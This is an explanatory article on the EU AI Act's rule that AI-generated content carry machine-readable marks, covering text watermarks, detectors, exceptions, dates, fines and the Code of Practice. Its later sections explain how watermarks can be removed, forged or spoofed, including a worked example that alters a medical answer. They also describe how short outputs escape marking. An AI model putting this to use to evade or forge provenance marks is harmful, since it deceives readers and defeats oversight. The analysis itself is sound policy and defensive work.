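# The European Union's rule that AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark

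## What was reported, and what a text watermark is

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU to mark their output so that a machine can recognise it as artificial. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers text, images, sound and video. For text, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all chosen a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but the company can test for.

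On 19 October 2026, the education magazine *Tech & Learning* presented the change as good news for the classroom. Ofgang (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, wrote that the technique "could soon provide a way for educators to tell" whether students have used AI. The subheading attributed the change to a new EU "ruling" forcing "giant AI companies" to act.

The marking rule comes from the AI Act, not a court ruling. The Act is a regulation, a form of EU law that binds companies directly. The EU adopted it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year, as Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The part about marking began to apply in August 2026. Ofgang's article does name the Act in the text below the headline. Euronews understated the measure's legal force by calling it a "guideline" in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory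 in the EU for companies* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, did publish *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, but they explain the law and bind nobody. A lawyer whom the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted while the guidelines were still a draft expected that the EU's highest court would eventually have to judge the Commission's reading of Article 50.

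The law applies to every "provider", whatever its size and whether or not it is based in the EU. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as any person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. A two-person start-up that sells an essay-writing assistant to Europeans is a provider, and so is a school publisher that commissions a tutoring chatbot and puts its own brand on it. Small and medium-sized firms face lower fines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

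Ofgang also wrote that companies "will have to watermark" their output. This is nearly right, but the Act prescribes no single technique, as Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox* points out. The Act allows for metadata, logs of what a provider's system has produced, and fingerprints, which are short codes that a provider computes from content and stores for later comparison.

The last correction concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Ofgang reported that Google was already watermarking text, Anthropic would follow with its Claude models, and OpenAI was "expected" to develop a method. OpenAI had already announced its method on 5 October, two weeks before Ofgang's report, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). By the next day, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) had described the method, called textGrain, and the plan to switch it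 on for EU users over the following weeks.

### How a watermark gets into a text

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes in small units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The text-analysis scholar Erz (2026) explains in *On AI Text Watermarking* that usually a few tokens are likely and a great many are unlikely. The program then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. This is partly why asking the same question twice gets two differently worded answers.

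Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates how a model draws its next word with a sentence about the day's weather that breaks off after "cold and". A model will almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit, and the reader will hardly care which appears. If the model gives these two words an equal chance, a random number ordinarily decides between them, like a coin toss.

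A watermark replaces the coin toss with a calculation that uses a key, a secret number held by the provider. At each step, the software feeds the key and the last few words of the text into the calculation, and the random-looking result decides between "overcast" and "grey". The result is always the same for a given key and set of preceding words, and different preceding words give a new result. The model therefore gains no general preference for "overcast", and may choose it in one sentence and "grey" three paragraphs later. The key also does not make unlikely words more likely. Anthropic's example is "nubilous", an obscure synonym that remains as improbable with the watermark as without it.

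Anthropic compares the arrangement to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting far into the sequence, instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knew pi and later saw the full list of moves could work out where they had probably come from.

Methods differ in how much they leave to chance. In Anthropic's account, the key and the preceding words determine the choice of word, while OpenAI's textGrain leaves the choice partly random. For *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in *China Science Daily*, Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) interviewed Li Xiang, first author of the technical paper on textGrain, who explained the principle with a simplified case of two equally likely words. Applied to the weather sentence, half of all possible keys raise the chance of "overcast" from 50% to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged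 over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance, and specialists call a watermark with this property "unbiased". Once the provider chooses one key, though, the odds at that point in the text shift, and a machine can later look for that shift.

None of this works where the model has no choice of next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, and a watermark that changed it would introduce an error. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying. The best answer is "To be, or not to be", and any change made for the watermark would be obvious and would spoil it. Entropy measures how much choice the model has. It is zero when the next token is certain and rises as more candidates become plausible. It is fairly high in an essay on friendship, but very low in a worked sum and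 in most computer code.

The name "watermark" can mislead. Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University whom Ofgang interviewed, began with the example of a banknote watermark, which anyone can check by eye. A text watermark, by contrast, adds no symbols, hidden characters or extra spaces. No single word reveals it either, because many people would have written "overcast" anyway.

### How a detector finds it

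The pattern becomes detectable over many such choices. A detector is a program that uses the key to estimate whether a text carries one provider's watermark. The simplest version works out which word the key favoured at each point in the text and counts how often the text uses that word.

If a passage has 100 places where two words would serve equally well, and each choice is independent of the others, a human author who doesn't know the key will match it in about 50 places by chance. At Li's figure of 70%, a model using the key will match it in about 70. With a threshold between the two, say 62, a detector will wrongly flag about 1% of unwatermarked passages and catch about 97% of watermarked ones.

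Engineers judge a detector by two figures. The detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that it flags, here 97%. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that it wrongly flags, here 1%. A stricter threshold lowers both. If the detector required 70 agreements instead of 62, it would wrongly flag only about one in 25,000 unwatermarked passages, but it would also miss about 45% of watermarked ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

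Length matters at least as much. In a passage with only 20 such places, the detector must require 16 agreements to keep false positives below 1%, and it will then find only about a quarter of the watermarked passages. Real detectors use subtler scoring but have the same limitation. Erz attributes it to too few data points, and Anthropic warns that detection works poorly on small samples and grows more confident as a passage gets longer. Fisher gave Ofgang the example of a student who asks a chatbot for a hundred words, which the college's submission software then recognises. A hundred words is about 130 tokens, which is shorter than the 200- and 400-token passages in the OpenAI results that Rijo reports. The detector missed some passages even at 200 tokens.

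The submission software would also need more than one detector. Each provider has its own key, and often its own method, so a program that detects Claude's watermark will find nothing in an essay from ChatGPT. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Anthropic states that its key cannot confirm that a text is human-written or detect text from another company's model. Erz overstates the case when he suggests, in a passage he calls a simplification, that the absence of a pattern makes human authorship reasonably certain.

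### Metadata and AI-text classifiers

People often confuse watermarks with metadata, which is information that a file carries about itself. A phone photo, for instance, usually includes a record of the date and the camera. Content Credentials are metadata built to an open standard called C2PA. They record how a file was made and include a cryptographic signature that lets software check who issued them. Anthropic attaches them to the image files that Claude produces, and OpenAI has added them to its images since 2024.

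A signed note can hold far more than a watermark can, including the history of a file's edits, but it can be lost because it is stored beside the content. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists how images lose the note: people strip it out, it disappears in uploads and downloads, and a screenshot or a change of file format can break it.

Text routinely loses its metadata. A word-processor file could in principle carry a signed note, but a chatbot's answer on a screen is only a string of characters. When a student copies the answer into an essay, the computer transfers only those characters, perhaps with their fonts and headings. The essay file has its own metadata, but this names the student as the author and gives the date the student created the file.

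According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a watermark stays with the text through copying and pasting and may survive some editing. It survives copying because it is a pattern in the words themselves. Fan observes that rephrasing every sentence destroys this pattern but can leave a note in the document's metadata in place.

AI-text classifiers, which many teachers know as "AI detectors", work differently. A classifier such as Pangram guesses from style, so it needs no key and no cooperation from the company that made the model. Anthropic's examples of habits that give models away include frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly".

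People guessed authors from their style long before language models existed. Erz cites a 1963 study that used statistics to identify who had written the *Federalist Papers*, the pseudonymous essays of 1787 and 1788 defending the proposed American constitution. He offers it as support for watermarking, but it is a precedent for the classifier, because nobody had planted a pattern in the essays and the researchers had to infer the author from the candidates' writing habits.

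The distinction matters because the two tools make different mistakes. A classifier can wrongly flag a student who happens to write the way models do, and it may flag the same student again the following week. A watermark detector doesn't measure style. In principle, it flags human text only when the words happen to fit a pattern set by a secret number, and whoever sets the threshold can decide beforehand roughly how often that will occur. However, a classifier can be run on text from any model, including the many that don't watermark their output.

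## Article 50 of the AI Act: the duty, the exceptions and the dates

The three sentences of Article 50(2) impose the duty to mark, set the standard the marking must meet, and list the exceptions. The official wording, with the amendments of July 2026, is in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The fullest explanation is in the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines less than two weeks before the duty began to apply, and left formal adoption until every translation was ready.

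### Who has to mark, and what

The duty falls on providers of AI systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content". It applies to the system that people use, such as a chatbot or an image generator, not the model inside it. A company that only publishes a model for others to build on therefore has no duty under Article 50, although the European Commission encourages it to build in marking. A start-up that builds an essay-writing app on the model may rely on a watermark supplied by the model's developer, but it must still show that its own product complies.

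The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, still leave a gap. If a student uses one at home to generate an essay, there may be no company that supplied a system, and in that case nobody had a duty to mark the essay.

The rule covers only sound, images, video, text and mixtures of these. It applies to partly artificial content too, such as a text that combines a person's paragraphs with a chatbot's. The European Commission excludes several kinds of output, reasoning that the rule exists to protect people from deception. These include single words, image captions, messages between machines that no human sees, and source code with its comments. On this reading, a chatbot's answer to a programming assignment needs no mark. Article 50(2) itself contains none of these exclusions, and a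 court could read it more strictly.

### "Machine-readable" and "detectable"

Providers must ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Providers have to meet both the marking and the detectability requirements.

A mark is machine-readable if software can find and extract it without human help. A line at the foot of the page reading "written by AI" may accompany such a mark but can't replace it. Providers may combine several techniques, and they don't have to record a file's full history.

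The European Commission reads "detectable" to mean that the provider must make a means of detection available to the people who may come across the content, and that the result must be one a human can understand. On this reading, a company that watermarks every answer but keeps the detector to itself doesn't comply, and a teacher who receives an essay should be able to check it, because the teacher has come across its content.

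The Commission would like detectors to follow public industry standards, so that anyone could build one and ideally run it on their own computer. Such standards may not exist yet for watermarks. Until they do, a provider may use its own detector, as long as it works with other companies' detectors.

Article 50(5) adds that people must receive the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The European Commission defines exposure, for this purpose, as the moment when someone decides to check a piece of content and opens the detector. This avoids a literal reading that might require providers to alert every reader of every generated text, but it also means that readers who never check will learn nothing from the mark.

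Checking for the mark should not reveal who asked for the text either. The duty concerns how content was made, and the guidelines rule out processing information about its creator for marking or detection. A teacher could learn that an essay came from a particular company's chatbot, but not whose account was used.

### Four qualities, as far as they are feasible

The marking and the detector must together be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission defines each word:

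- **Effective:** the provider's solution detects its own marks and lets people tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it does so accurately under normal conditions, across the whole variety of content that the system produces.
- **Robust:** it remains accurate after common alterations and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** it works across different systems and companies, whatever marking technique each provider has chosen.

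For text, reliability depends on the detection rate and the false positive rate on unedited chatbot output, and robustness depends on the same two rates after a person has edited it. Neither Article 50(2) nor these definitions set a threshold for either rate, so a provider whose detector misses a third of edited passages can't tell from the law whether that is good enough.

Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a provider can't use its own lack of money or engineers as an excuse. The state of the art means accepted good practice, so providers don't have to adopt techniques that are still experimental, but they do have to improve their marking as practice improves.

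The cost of marking can justify a lower standard where a mark would do little good. Metadata is enough for a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle. Strictly technical documents that only a limited group of staff will see may need no mark. A virtual-reality scene that disappears as the user watches it may also need no mark, if marking isn't feasible and the user knows that AI is producing the scene.

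These last two examples are hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 50(2). Feasibility and cost limit the four qualities, but the sentence that imposes the duty to mark contains no such limit. A provider can therefore argue from the text that no watermark in a fifty-word answer could be robust, but it has less basis for leaving the answer unmarked. The guidelines are more lenient than the Act here, and they aren't binding, so a company that relies on them takes some risk.

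### The three exceptions

A system is exempt from the duty to the extent that it performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". The second exception covers systems that leave the content and meaning of the user's material much the same. The European Commission gives one set of examples for both exceptions, and another of changes that do require a mark.

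| | No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting spelling and grammar; minor stylistic polishing; translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Minor cropping; removing red-eye; blurring faces; colouring a black-and-white photograph | Replacing a face; adding or removing people or objects so that the meaning changes |
| Sound and video | Reducing noise; transcribing a conversation; small changes of playback speed | Imitating a particular person's voice; realistic footage of events that never happened |

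The test is whether the change affects the meaning, style or intent of the original. Spelling corrections are easy to classify, but a request to "make this sound more professional" is harder because minor polishing of style is exempt and a change of style is not. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment. A watermarking program, however, has to act while the model is writing, before anyone can compare the finished text with the draft. Unless the provider sorts requests in advance, the simplest course is to mark everything. The exceptions allow this because they remove a duty without prohibiting marking, which is relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's marking of edited text.

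The table includes translation, which the Commission counts as a minor alteration because the meaning stays the same, even though the model chooses every word of the translated text.

Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences are also exempt. The European Commission reads this exception as requiring an explicit law that allows the authorities to use the system without the usual transparency, so police use alone isn't enough.

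### Visible labels under Article 50(4)

The provider must add the hidden mark. Article 50(4) also requires a visible label, which the deployer must add. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in a professional capacity. A newspaper whose editors draft articles with a chatbot is a deployer, but its individual journalists are not, because they work under its instructions. A company that orders an advertisement and has no say in whether the agency uses AI isn't a deployer either.

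The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify. Its examples include a lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't qualify, because nobody would believe it. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

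The other part covers text and is much narrower than the marking duty. It applies only to text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". To count as published, a text must be open to a fairly large and indeterminate number of readers, which excludes private messages and text on a company's internal network. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media has to label it, unless a human has reviewed it. A shop's AI-written product description usually needs no label, but it may need one if it includes claims about health or safety.

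People must be able to see or hear the label without any special tool, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's machine-readable watermark as its disclosure.

No label is necessary where the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility for the publication". The European Commission interprets this to mean that the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system isn't enough. The text loses the exemption if someone uses AI to rework its substance after the editor has approved it. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to reach them.

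### Four texts under both paragraphs

If an office worker asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email to a client, the provider doesn't have to mark the result, because this is standard editing. The text would also leave little room for a watermark, since the model copies nearly every word from the draft. If the worker instead supplies a few bullet points and asks for an email, the model is generating new content and the provider must mark it. The employer doesn't have to label either version, because the European Commission treats private correspondence as unpublished even when it is professional.

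Article 50(2) has no artistic exemption, so the provider of the AI system must mark an AI-written novel like any other generated text. Article 50(4) doesn't require the novelist who sells it to tell readers that AI wrote it, because the definition of a deepfake doesn't include text and the Commission lists fantasy novels among the texts that don't inform the public on matters of public interest. By contrast, the Commission says that a self-published, AI-generated book about climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it.

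A newspaper may print an AI-written report about a town council without telling readers that AI wrote it if an editor has checked the facts, had the power to reject the piece, and approved it under the newspaper's responsibility. The AI provider's duty to mark the text has no exemption for editorial approval, so the printed article may still carry a watermark that a detector can find. Finding one wouldn't show that the newspaper had broken the law.

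When a student has a chatbot write an essay, the chatbot's provider has to mark the text, but the AI Act puts no duty on the student. It exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal, non-professional activity" from the obligations of deployers, and the European Commission gives "students using AI to write their homework" as an example. Deployers also have to disclose AI-generated text only if it is published to inform the public, and an essay handed to a teacher isn't. For that reason, a ghostwriter who sells essays for a living wouldn't have to disclose either, even though the exemption for personal use doesn't cover professional work.

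Article 50 doesn't forbid the student to remove the watermark, either. The Commission encourages online platforms and other distributors to preserve marks but doesn't require them to. Whether the student has to declare the use of AI, and what happens if they don't, depends on the school or university's rules and any other law that applies.

Because of the exceptions, a teacher also cannot always tell from the mark whether the ideas in an essay are the student's own. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has a chatbot translate it into English, the provider may not have to mark the translation. If the provider marks it anyway, the essay will carry a watermark even though the argument is entirely the student's.

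### The dates

Article 50 was due to apply two years after the AI Act entered into force, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave some companies more time. This regulation amends the AI Act and two other laws. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, followed on 29 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

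The amendment adds a paragraph to Article 111 of the AI Act. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council said the extra four months gave providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the deadline, and Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of the grace period that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

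Systems that came to market on or after 2 August had to comply from the start. Deployers got no extra time either, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so their duty to label deepfakes and public-interest texts has applied in full since that date.

It is less clear whether an old chatbot kept its grace period if a company put a new model into it during those four months. For high-risk systems, a separate category under the Act, a significant change of design ends the grace period. The new paragraph on marking contains no such condition.

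The dates matter to anyone checking student work because an unmarked text from the autumn of 2026 may be lawful. A chatbot that was available in July could go on producing unwatermarked essays through October and November. Providers also don't have to mark anything their systems generated before 2 August. The rule for labels is different. According to the European Commission, a public-interest text that AI wrote in July needs a label if the deployer publishes it in August or later, unless an editor has taken responsibility for it.

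### Enforcement and fines

Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole supervision of AI systems when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds its app on another company's model generally answers to a national market surveillance authority, as does a newspaper that fails to label an article.

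Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a teacher or a university, may complain. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a provider, and the AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU and order a company to give access to its system. A company under investigation may offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of pursuing the case further.

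The maximum fine for a breach of Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two figures applies, and the 2026 amendments extend this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The authorities may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments under the Code of Practice. If a company defies a decision of the AI Office, it can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

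The public may not learn of a case when it begins. The AI Office must notify the company when it opens an investigation, but it only has to publish later decisions, such as those that make commitments binding, find a breach, impose periodic penalties or close a case without finding a breach. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. For systems already on the market in July, failure to mark output became a breach only on 2 December 2026.

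## The Code of Practice: what signatories promise, and who stays outside

Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not specify a technique or any figures. The Code of Practice describes what a provider should build and test. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can cite the Code when an authority asks how they comply.

### How the Code came about, and what a signature is worth

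The AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging codes of this kind. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) dates the call for participants to 4 September 2025. More than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, according to a European Commission Q&A page. Six independent experts wrote the text and revised it over three rounds of consultation. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, chaired the group that dealt with marking.

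The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) appeared on 10 June, less than eight weeks before Article 50(2) began to apply. It has one part for providers, on hidden marks, and another for deployers, on visible labels. A company can sign either part or both, but it has to accept every commitment in any part it signs.

A code has its full legal value only after the authorities have judged it adequate. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Commission issued a favourable opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, followed on 9 July. Signatories can now rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance to any supervising authority in the EU.

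The text states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so an authority can still find a signatory in breach if its watermark fails in practice. Morais Leitão describes adherence as evidence in the company's favour and a possible mitigating factor.

Nobody has to sign the Code, and in that sense the European Commission is right that it adds no obligations to those in the Act. But the Act's preamble lists logs and fingerprints among the possible techniques, and the Code doesn't accept either of them alone. The Code also requires two kinds of mark on most files, while the Commission's guidelines allow a single technique if it is good enough. The drafters say that no single technique is good enough yet for most content. A signatory may later switch to a different method, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

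About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The European Commission's list (2026) had grown to 266 by 18 November, with 103 signatories to the provider part and 219 to the deployer part, so 56 organisations had signed both. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. For anyone reading student essays, the total matters less than the fact that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and the French company Mistral have all signed the provider part.

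### Five ways to recognise AI-written text

The Commission paid for three expert studies to inform the drafting, one on text, one on sound, and one on images and video. It released them together on 8 May 2026 (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). Giovanni Puccetti of the Institute of Science and Technologies of Information in Pisa completed the text study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), in January. He sorts the known methods into five families: watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging, and detection without marks.

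Watermarking uses a key to steer the model's choice of words. Nobody can add this kind of watermark to a finished text, so a start-up that builds an app on another company's model depends on whoever runs that model to add it.

Structural marking puts the pattern into the model itself by altering its weights, the numbers set in training that the model uses to calculate which word is likely to come next. The model then produces marked text whatever program it runs in.

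A signed note in a file's metadata can include a hash, a short code computed from the exact text. If one character changes, the code no longer matches. This check is almost never wrong as long as the note stays with the text.

With logging, the provider keeps a copy of everything its system writes and searches the collection for passages similar to a suspect text. This can identify a paraphrase that has lost its watermark. The provider sets how similar two texts must be to count as a match, and a lower threshold catches more paraphrases but also wrongly flags more human texts. But Puccetti argues that storing every output would prevent users from exercising their right under EU data protection law to have their conversations deleted.

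AI-text classifiers try to detect AI-generated text without marks. Some are trained on large collections of texts labelled as human or AI-generated. Their training examples limit them, so one trained only on news will miss AI-generated poems. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because models on average produce likelier words than people do. This works best when the measuring model resembles the one that wrote the text, but the person checking usually can't know which model that was.

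Puccetti rates all five on scales with five steps. Three of the scales bear most directly on whether a mark can be trusted.

| Method | Telling AI text from human text | Editing it withstands | How easily outsiders can learn to imitate or evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Very high | Moderate | Partly, with considerable expertise |
| Structural marking | High | Moderate | By training on many samples |
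| Signed metadata | Near-perfect | None | Not without secret information |
| Logging | Very high | Significant, but less than half the words | Partly, with considerable expertise |
| Detection without marks | High | Moderate | By training on many samples |

The ratings are his own judgements of the published research. His rating for detection without marks looks generous, since he also reports that classifiers do well on curated test sets but much less well in real use, and that paraphrasing defeats them.

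None of the five families meets every requirement of the law. Signed metadata does best on two of these scales but fails completely on the third. Watermarking does fairly well on all three, but people can still remove or forge a watermark. None of the five is interoperable unless the companies cooperate. Puccetti proposes a shared checking service as one remedy.

### Why a mark can't easily be both durable and unforgeable

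A watermark that survives a student's light revision will also survive a light revision made with malicious intent. The arithmetic of a simple watermark shows how much of the text someone could change without removing the mark.

Suppose a chatbot writes 400 tokens, about 300 words, on the safety of a medicine. At each step, the key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model favours tokens from one of them. A human text of this length would contain about 200 favoured tokens by chance. In Puccetti's example, 72% of the tokens in a watermarked passage are favoured, which would be 288 here. The detector in his example flags a text only if its count is four standard deviations above chance. The standard deviation for 400 tokens is 10, so the threshold is 240.

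Suppose someone then edits the answer. If each division depends on the four preceding tokens, as the inventors of this method recommend, changing one token disturbs the pattern there and at the next four tokens. Each of these five tokens now has a 50% chance of being favoured instead of 72%, so the edit removes 5 × 0.22, or about 1.1 favoured tokens on average. The editor could change more than 40 scattered tokens before the count fell from 288 to 240. Changing "safe" to "fatal" may take only one, and the detector would still attribute the text to the provider's chatbot, including a warning that the chatbot never wrote.

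Specialists call this spoofing. A signed note prevents it, because the altered word no longer matches the hash and nobody can produce a new signature without the provider's private key. But anyone can delete the note, leaving nothing for a checker to find.

Using both marks helps only partly. Puccetti points out that an attacker can remove the note and then alter the text, and the watermark will still identify the altered version as AI-generated. The missing note wouldn't be evidence of tampering, because ordinary copying and pasting also removes it.

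Outsiders can also forge a watermark without starting from a marked text on the same subject. Jovanović and colleagues (2024), whose work Puccetti reviews, sent many requests to a watermarked model and worked out enough of the pattern to imitate it. This knowledge also made the watermark easier to remove. Gu and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can learn to write with the watermark. A detector might then attribute a text to a company whose system did not write it.

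Researchers disagree about how far removal can go. Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that no strong watermark can withstand a patient attacker. Their method repeatedly makes small changes to a text, keeping those that don't reduce its quality, until the watermark is gone. It needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. However, the proof assumes that the attacker can reliably judge quality and can make changes that preserve it. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tested the attack and found that watermarks can resist it in practice. Puccetti takes this result as a reason to trust experiments over theory alone. But the experiments don't address simpler attacks, and he counts paraphrasing by a second AI system among the ways to lose a watermark.

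### What signatories promise to mark

For general-purpose chatbots, Puccetti recommended watermarks and signed metadata as the main methods, with logging and classifiers as possible additions. The Code has the same order of priority. Signatories promise to mark images, sound, video and text inside a file in two ways, with a signed note in the metadata and an invisible watermark in the content. They may also add logs or fingerprints. "Free-form text", such as an answer in a chat window, needs only a watermark because it has no file to hold a note.

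| Output | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, sound and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required, except in very short text |
| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |

The marks on an essay can thus depend on how a student exports it from the chatbot. A downloaded Word document should contain both a signed note and a watermark, while text copied from the chat window keeps only the watermark.

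The note must record whether AI generated or altered the content, and it must carry a time stamp if the system has access to the time. The Code also encourages signatories to name the company and the AI system. It discourages recording sensitive information about users or businesses, and signatories that record personal details must comply with data protection law.

A signatory that keeps logs for this purpose may store only what its system produced, not the user's prompts, and must let users control what it keeps and for how long. These conditions address part of Puccetti's objection, but a user who has the logs deleted also removes the evidence needed for a later search.

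### The 200-token threshold

The Code exempts very short text from watermarking. The limit is currently 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because the drafters judged that shorter texts often can't carry a watermark with even basic reliability. They expect the limit to fall as methods improve. Providers have to watermark text above the limit, even though detection will be less certain than in a very long text.

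Bontcheva has also defended the threshold by arguing that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts. She added that the drafters had discussed the figure with major providers, which have to meet it, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Laboratory results suggest that the figure is conservative. Puccetti cites Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023), who could reliably detect watermarked text from as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits replaced up to half of the tokens. The result depended heavily on how much the model's word choice could vary, so it wouldn't apply to every kind of answer. Most studies Puccetti reviewed tested only texts of at least 30 to 50 words, because performance drops sharply below that.

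The exemption covers much of what a student might ask for. The hundred-word request in Sarah Fisher's example falls below the limit, as does a single paragraph, a short answer or a conclusion. A student could assemble a whole essay from such pieces, and a signatory could leave them all unwatermarked without breaking its promise.

A provider may find it simpler to watermark everything, because the software has to start marking with the first few words, before the length of the answer is certain. If it marks short answers too, all with the same key, the pattern can accumulate across an essay assembled from several answers. The Code permits this but doesn't require it.

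### Preserving marks and testing them

Signatories promise to use their best efforts to preserve metadata marks. If a user uploads a marked picture and asks for a change, the system should keep any existing mark it can recognise, or replace it with accurate information. Signatories' terms of use or documentation must also forbid users to deliberately remove or tamper with these marks.

These promises concern metadata. If a student pastes an answer from ChatGPT into Claude and asks for a fresh version, the Code doesn't oblige Anthropic to preserve OpenAI's watermark. Preserving it would hardly be possible, since rewriting the answer changes the words that carry it. The new version may carry Claude's own watermark instead.

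Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get round any kind of machine-readable mark. This forbids a program sold for removing watermarks from essays, but it seems to allow a general chatbot that can rephrase a paragraph, because the chatbot has other purposes. The promise doesn't bind companies that haven't signed.

Signatories must test their marks before a system comes to market and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. They measure error rates on their own output and on other content, including texts of different lengths and on different subjects. The tests must also cover alterations. For text, the Code's examples include swapping words, inserting or deleting characters, replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and printing a page and scanning it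 again.

Signatories must also test whether an attacker could copy a mark onto other content, remove it, or alter marked content to misrepresent where it came from. The spoofed medical answer is an example of the third attack.

The Code calls for a "high level of reliability", as far as technically feasible, but sets no pass-or-fail error rate. Until the field has recognised benchmarks, each company may use its own, so two signatories could report the same detection rate after testing very different kinds of paraphrase. The Code doesn't require them to publish the results, though authorities can demand documentation and access to the marking and detection tools. A teacher who wants to know how often a given watermark survives rewriting has to rely on what the provider chooses to disclose.

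Signatories also promise to provide a means of detecting their marks. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

### Large providers that have not signed

Several large developers of generative AI were missing from the list on 18 November, including Amazon, Apple, the image-generation company Midjourney and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were also missing. The list doesn't include reasons, and a company missing from it may still mark its output.

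Article 50(2) binds companies that haven't signed the Code just as it binds signatories, for every system they offer in the EU. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that declining to sign isn't a breach. To show that it complies, a signatory can refer to the Code, while a non-signatory has to explain and document why its own measures are sufficient, and should expect more requests for information or access. Morais Leitão adds that a non-signatory may have to justify its measures separately to different authorities.

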